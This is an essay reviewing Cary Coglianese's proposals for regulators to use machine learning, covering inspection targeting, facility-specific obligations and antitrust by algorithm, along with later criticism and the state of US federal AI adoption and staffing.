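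Choosing which chemicals to test in the laboratory is like choosing which factories to inspect, but it is easier in one way. A factory manager who expects an inspector can hide a leak, whereas a chemical's properties stay the same whether or not it is being tested. However, the less a new chemical resembles those in the database, the less reliable the prediction is. The EPA still has to test some chemicals with low scores to find out how often the model misses a dangerous one.

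Coglianese also imagined fully automated monitoring, with remote sensors or infrared cameras measuring a plant's emissions in real time. The government could then set a limit and let each plant decide how to meet it. He warned in a note that companies may game such limits. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests than on the road. Continuous monitoring would make this harder because the software would have no separate test to recognize.

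In a 2023 Wisconsin trial close to this idea, Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*) used software to search near-daily satellite images for manure on farm fields in winter, when it easily runs off frozen ground into rivers. Wisconsin generally bans farms with at least 1,000 "animal units" from spreading liquid manure in February and March. State officials and an environmental group each checked the software's detections, and the group's volunteers drove about 4,300 miles to check them. Both confirmed a similar share.

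But the rules didn't prohibit 82 percent of the spreading that the state confirmed. A farm with 999 animal units could legally do what a farm with 1,001 could not, and even the larger farm could do it on January 31. The environmental group liked the tool because it wanted to know how much manure was on the snow, whether or not the spreading was legal. The state wanted clear violations, found few, and had little enthusiasm for continuing to use the tool. Coglianese writes in the chapter that algorithms need clearly defined objectives. This one had a clear objective, finding manure, but the state's objective was to find violations.

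### Obligations customized to each facility

Coglianese's most ambitious suggestion in the 2020 chapter is to tailor regulatory obligations to each business. A rule fitted to each farm's risk of runoff, for example, wouldn't need a cutoff at 1,000 animals. He writes that Amazon and Netflix now give people personalized recommendations and asks, "Why not make regulatory obligations customized too?" He expects that many business leaders would prefer individual performance targets to "crude, one-size-fits-all rules".

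Customized pollution targets can save money. Suppose one factory can cut its pollution for $10 a kilogram and another for $100. If each has to cut 50 kilograms, the total cost is $5,500. If the first factory cuts all 100, the cost is $1,000 and the river is just as clean. A tax of $50 a kilogram would have much the same effect, because the first factory would cut its pollution to avoid the tax and the second would pay it, and the government wouldn't have to predict either factory's costs. Customized targets make more sense where a kilogram of pollution does more damage in one place than another, though a tax could also vary by place.

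Individual targets also look unfair. If the algorithm gives the stricter target to the factory that can cut pollution cheaply, the system penalizes its owner for being good at the job, while a competitor has to do less. Both owners then have a reason to look less capable than they are. General rules at least aim to treat firms equally, and this system would deliberately abandon that aim.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat defend doing so in their book *Personalized Law*. On Oxford Law Blogs (2022), they point out that the law already responds to circumstances, for instance by requiring stronger warnings on more dangerous products, but rarely considers who a person is. In a chapter called *Personalization and Distributive Justice*, they argue that treating people differently doesn't violate equality before the law, because a just system should take account of differences in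 what people need or deserve. Their argument is persuasive when everyone agrees on which differences are relevant, but it is less helpful with the two factories, where the dispute is about whether being able to cut pollution cheaply should count against a firm.

Coglianese responded to the book in *Moving Toward Personalized Law*. In the abstract, he names three obstacles to personalized law, "completeness, consensus, and currency", and argues that it doesn't have to be perfect, only better than today's imperfect rules. He doesn't mention equal treatment there, but the comparison partly answers that concern, because general rules can also treat similar cases unequally. Wisconsin's general rule, for example, treats two nearly identical farms very differently.

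Uniform rules are easier to check than individual targets. A Wisconsin farmer can count her animals and see that her neighbor faces the same limit, but a factory owner with an individual target has to trust the agency's model or challenge it. Inspection targeting mostly avoids this problem because every site stays under the same rules. If the model wrongly flags a compliant firm, the firm gets an unnecessary inspection, while a wrong target could cost it money every year.

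## Reception, criticism and government practice, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 article has drawn little visible response. The easily found citations are all in Coglianese's own later work, though other scholars may well have cited it too. The only easily found discussion by someone else is Bassett's summary, which covers the 2016 essay. That summary appeared in The Regulatory Review, where Coglianese is the faculty adviser, so it is hardly an independent review.

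One likely reason is that scholars who want to cite Coglianese on algorithms in government can cite the better-known *Regulating by Robot*, which came out a year earlier and is about six times as long. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites the earlier paper among several visions of a transformed government that "remain unrealized".

### Antitrust by Algorithm

Coglianese used the article most in a 2022 paper with Lai on antitrust law, which forbids firms to fix prices or abuse a monopoly. *Antitrust by Algorithm* argues that the agencies enforcing this law will need machine learning to keep up with the firms they watch. A footnote cites the 2018 article, with its title slightly wrong, for "a similar argument, but for regulators more generally".

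Coglianese and Lai write that for decades antitrust agencies could keep pace with the economy by hiring. The US Federal Trade Commission has about 600 people on antitrust work and the Justice Department about 750. Coglianese and Lai doubt that more staff will be enough now that software sets so many prices. They cite a study of Amazon in which prices set by algorithms fluctuated ten times as much as prices set by people.

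Software can also keep prices high without anyone planning it or the sellers talking to each other. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $5. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. At $10, each shop makes $250 a day. If one cuts its price to $8, it makes $300 a day until the other follows, and then each makes $150. A shop whose rival checks prices once a month might find the cut worthwhile. But if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the gain disappears. A program that learns from experience will then stop cutting prices, and customers will keep paying $10.

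An agency's software might detect that the two prices never fall. But the law on price fixing generally requires an agreement, and there isn't one here. Uber won a case over its surge pricing because the arbitrator found no evidence that drivers had agreed to charge the same fares. The cases that Coglianese and Lai describe as successes for the authorities, such as one against two British poster sellers, involved people who had agreed to fix prices and then used software to do it.

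Antitrust supports only part of the 2018 argument. Better analysis would help an agency find suspicious prices, but it can't make them illegal. In an article for ProMarket, a site linked to the University of Chicago, Coglianese accepts that antitrust authorities also "may well need to modify" some rules.

### From legality to a test for agencies

The 2018 article assumes that agencies may lawfully use machine learning, as Coglianese and Lehr had argued in *Regulating by Robot*. They considered two ambitious uses there. In "adjudicating by algorithm", a program decides individual cases, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. In "rulemaking by robot", people would still write the candidate rules, but a program would help choose the best one, using a simulation of how firms or individuals behave. In their summary for Oxford Law Blogs, they expected such tools to improve accuracy and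 efficiency and reduce human bias "when used sensibly".

As Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes in 2024. The same year it held that people facing civil penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury. Neither ruling seems to affect how an agency chooses factories to inspect. The ambitious uses of algorithms are harder to defend legally, since an algorithm can hardly impose a fine that a defendant has the right to contest before a jury.

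In 2020 Coglianese turned from whether agencies may use machine learning to when they should. He wrote a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, begins with human failings, among them fatigue, poor memory, racial bias and a tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. He then gives officials three things to consider:

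- whether the task suits machine learning at all, which requires a well-defined objective, a repeated task and a large amount of data
- whether the tool would produce better outcomes than the current process
- whether courts and the public would accept it

Inspection targeting does well on this test because an agency inspects similar factories year after year and has the records. Some of the 2018 article's examples do badly. A gene therapy designed for one patient is close to a one-off and comes with very little data. A lender that makes a million loans a year would pass only if the regulator could get the records, and Coglianese notes in ProMarket that firms are often reluctant to share them. This is a problem for the 2018 argument, because the newest products, which are the reason for wanting smarter regulators, often come with the least data for machine learning.

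Coglianese and Lai's *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), in the Duke Law Journal, takes up the report's comparison between people and machines. They treat human decision-making as an algorithm too, so an agency is always choosing between two imperfect procedures. If officials wrongly deny 8 out of every 100 valid benefit claims and a program would wrongly deny 5, then on this view the agency has a good reason to switch, even though the program would still wrong some claimants.

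That is the right comparison to start with, but a single error rate doesn't show whether the same mistakes recur. A hundred officials make different mistakes, so a claimant whom one official turns down might succeed with another. A program will make the same mistake in every similar case, perhaps against the same small group each time. But a repeated mistake is easier to find, and the agency can correct it everywhere at once.

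Coglianese's wording has also softened in places. In the 2018 abstract, Coglianese wrote that government "will need to" build its own capacity for optimization. In a 2023 article on regulating machine learning, the wording was that regulators "should also consider" using such tools themselves. The later wording fits better with the 2020 report's test for when to use machine learning, since such a test is useful only if agencies should sometimes decide against using it.

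### Accurate predictions, poor decisions

The three objections below bear on the 2018 article's thesis, though none was written as a reply to it. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang and her co-authors argue that accurate predictions about people may not lead to good decisions about them. Even if a risk score like the one in Allegheny County correctly predicts that a child is in danger, the caseworker still has to decide whether to remove the child or help the parents, and the score doesn't show which would do more good.

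Coglianese answers, in both ProMarket and the 2020 report, that a tool doesn't have to work perfectly as long as it outperforms the current process. A caseworker who relies on experience doesn't know for certain what removing a child would do either. This is a fair reply, but it means an agency would have to show that children fare better when caseworkers use the model, not just that the model predicts danger better than caseworkers do.

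The objection is weaker against inspection targeting, where a wrong prediction does little harm and where, in the OSHA research, predicted injuries alone were enough to choose nearly the best set of sites. It is stronger against the customized pollution targets in Coglianese's 2020 chapter, because the prediction would largely determine what each firm has to do.

### Overseeing a more capable agency

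Caputo's objection concerns the people who are supposed to oversee regulators. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" that goes back to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. Courts and legislatures couldn't work out what a fair freight rate was, so Congress handed the problem to experts. But judges couldn't tell whether the experts were right. Nearly a century later, during deliberations over an air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

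Judges dealt with this by reviewing an agency's procedures instead of its conclusions. They checked whether it had kept a record, given reasons and answered its critics. Each requirement made sense alone, but together they made government slow and even harder to follow. Caputo's example is a recent change to the national limit on fine soot. To change that one number, the EPA took three years, processed 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. He sees the Supreme Court's recent rulings as an attempt to make government simple enough to understand again, even though that makes it less capable.

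Optimizing regulation as Coglianese wants could make it even harder for judges to understand the models agencies rely on, because a judge who struggles with a pollution model will find the EPA's random forest at least as hard.

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese argues that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than the current system. An official may quietly pursue her own goals, whereas a program optimizes a written objective that Congress could in principle read. But that helps only if the objective captures what Congress wanted. Wisconsin's manure detector did what its designers specified, but most of the spreading it found was legal.

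Caputo thinks AI could help overseers as well as agencies, by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions on which a decision depends. He also proposes three changes to the law. An agency would keep a file on each AI system it uses, covering the system's purpose, test results and versions. It would have to go through a new public process if an update to the system amounted to changing a rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, instead of deferring to expertise in general.

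These proposals would treat some of Coglianese's suggestions differently from others. Updating the model that picks the EPA's inspection sites probably wouldn't require a new process, because every site would still be under the same rules. But if a model set each factory's pollution limit, an update could change the law for thousands of factories at once, and their owners would surely want a say.

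Caputo also questions the 2018 recommendations. He accepts that hiring rules, purchasing rules and tight budgets hold agencies back, but he gives more weight to procedure. An agency that redesigns its work has to change regulations, get approval from other parts of government and expect lawsuits from whoever loses by the change. Better staff and computers won't remove those obstacles, but they might still help a lot with targeting inspections, where an agency can usually change its methods without writing a new rule.

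### Data and overconfidence

The third objection predates both the article and the 2016 essay. Susan Dudley made it in *With Data, Will Regulators Show Humility or Hubris?* (2015), a GW Regulatory Studies Center essay prepared for a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation event. She starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no planner can gather all the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people. Prices combine that knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Dudley fears that big data will tempt regulators to think they can now do the planner's job, and to write ever more detailed rules.

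She argues that more data won't necessarily correct them, because an agency with a single mission tends to discount evidence against the action it already prefers. The same technology also makes some regulation less necessary. Customers once had little way to know whether a distant seller was honest, but now they can read reviews.

Coglianese addresses this kind of argument in his later essay on new technology, without mentioning Dudley's essay. He writes that many people ignore the information they are given and that some technical risks are too complex for a simple disclosure. He adds that customers will not put enough pressure on a firm whose product mainly harms other people.

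Coglianese could also reply that reviews are less useful in an optimizing economy, because they work best when everyone buys the same thing. If a lender offers each applicant a different interest rate, an applicant can learn little from another borrower's five-star review. Reviewers can also miss hazards. An Airbnb guest can report that a room was clean, but she probably hasn't checked the wiring.

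Hayek's point still counts against customized pollution targets, because they depend on costs that each factory's owner knows best. Targeting inspections requires less of that knowledge, and officials can check the results. The fear of overconfidence is a reason to keep testing the model against random inspections and the choices of experienced staff.

### Federal computers and staff

Coglianese described a government poorly equipped to optimize. In his 2020 chapter, he cited a 2016 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that three-quarters of federal spending on information technology went to keeping old systems running. More than a third of federal employees would be eligible to retire by 2020, and a quarter of the EPA's staff already were. He thought the retirements were a chance to hire people with better analytical skills.

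According to Caputo, the GAO still listed federal information technology as a high-risk area in 2025, with annual spending above $100 billion. It found that projects "too frequently fail or incur cost overruns and schedule slippages". This doesn't rule out improvement since 2016, because the GAO was measuring something different, but federal systems were still far from the computing infrastructure that Coglianese had in mind.

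On staffing, the government has mostly done the opposite of what the paper recommends. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs, and the next month he ordered seven government bodies to shrink to the minimum the law requires. In 2026 the administration created a category of career officials whom it can dismiss at will. Agencies may still have hired some data scientists, but Coglianese notes in ProMarket that private firms already pay such people more, and a job with less security is harder to fill.

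The White House has pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. Caputo reports that they had listed 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026. About one in eight was labeled "high-impact", which requires extra risk management. The total covers far more than regulation, so it doesn't show how many of these tools help to oversee private firms or how well they work.

Coglianese also wanted agencies to use machines, but he gave priority to people. In ProMarket, he adds that even an agency that hires contractors needs some experts of its own. An agency that buys a model after losing the staff who could test it is likely to trust it too much or ignore it.

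The technology has also moved beyond what Coglianese described. The machine learning in his proposals mostly makes predictions, such as which factory is breaking the law. Language models can read and write, which is much of what regulators do. At one minute per comment, an official would need nearly 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, to read the 700,000 comments on the soot rule. A language model could sort and summarize them far faster. Caputo thinks current systems could do much of this work, provided agencies test them for each kind of task. They could also help an inspector with no programming skills analyze a lender's records, though someone would still have to judge whether the analysis was sound.

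Caputo believes the gap between regulators and business is growing. He writes that regulated firms have tools regulators cannot match, and that agencies can't oversee firms effectively if they don't understand how those firms operate. Coglianese makes a very similar argument, though Caputo is much more worried about accountability.

Yet most businesses are not obviously ahead of the government. Census Bureau surveys show that only a minority of US firms use AI. That share isn't directly comparable with the 3,611 federal uses, because the surveys count firms and the federal list counts tools. Counting firms also understates how much of the economy AI reaches, because it gives a corner shop the same weight as Amazon. But adoption is higher in the technology and information sector, which suggests that the mismatch is wider in some industries than in others. A regulator of online platforms may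 therefore need Coglianese's recommendations more urgently than a restaurant inspector does.
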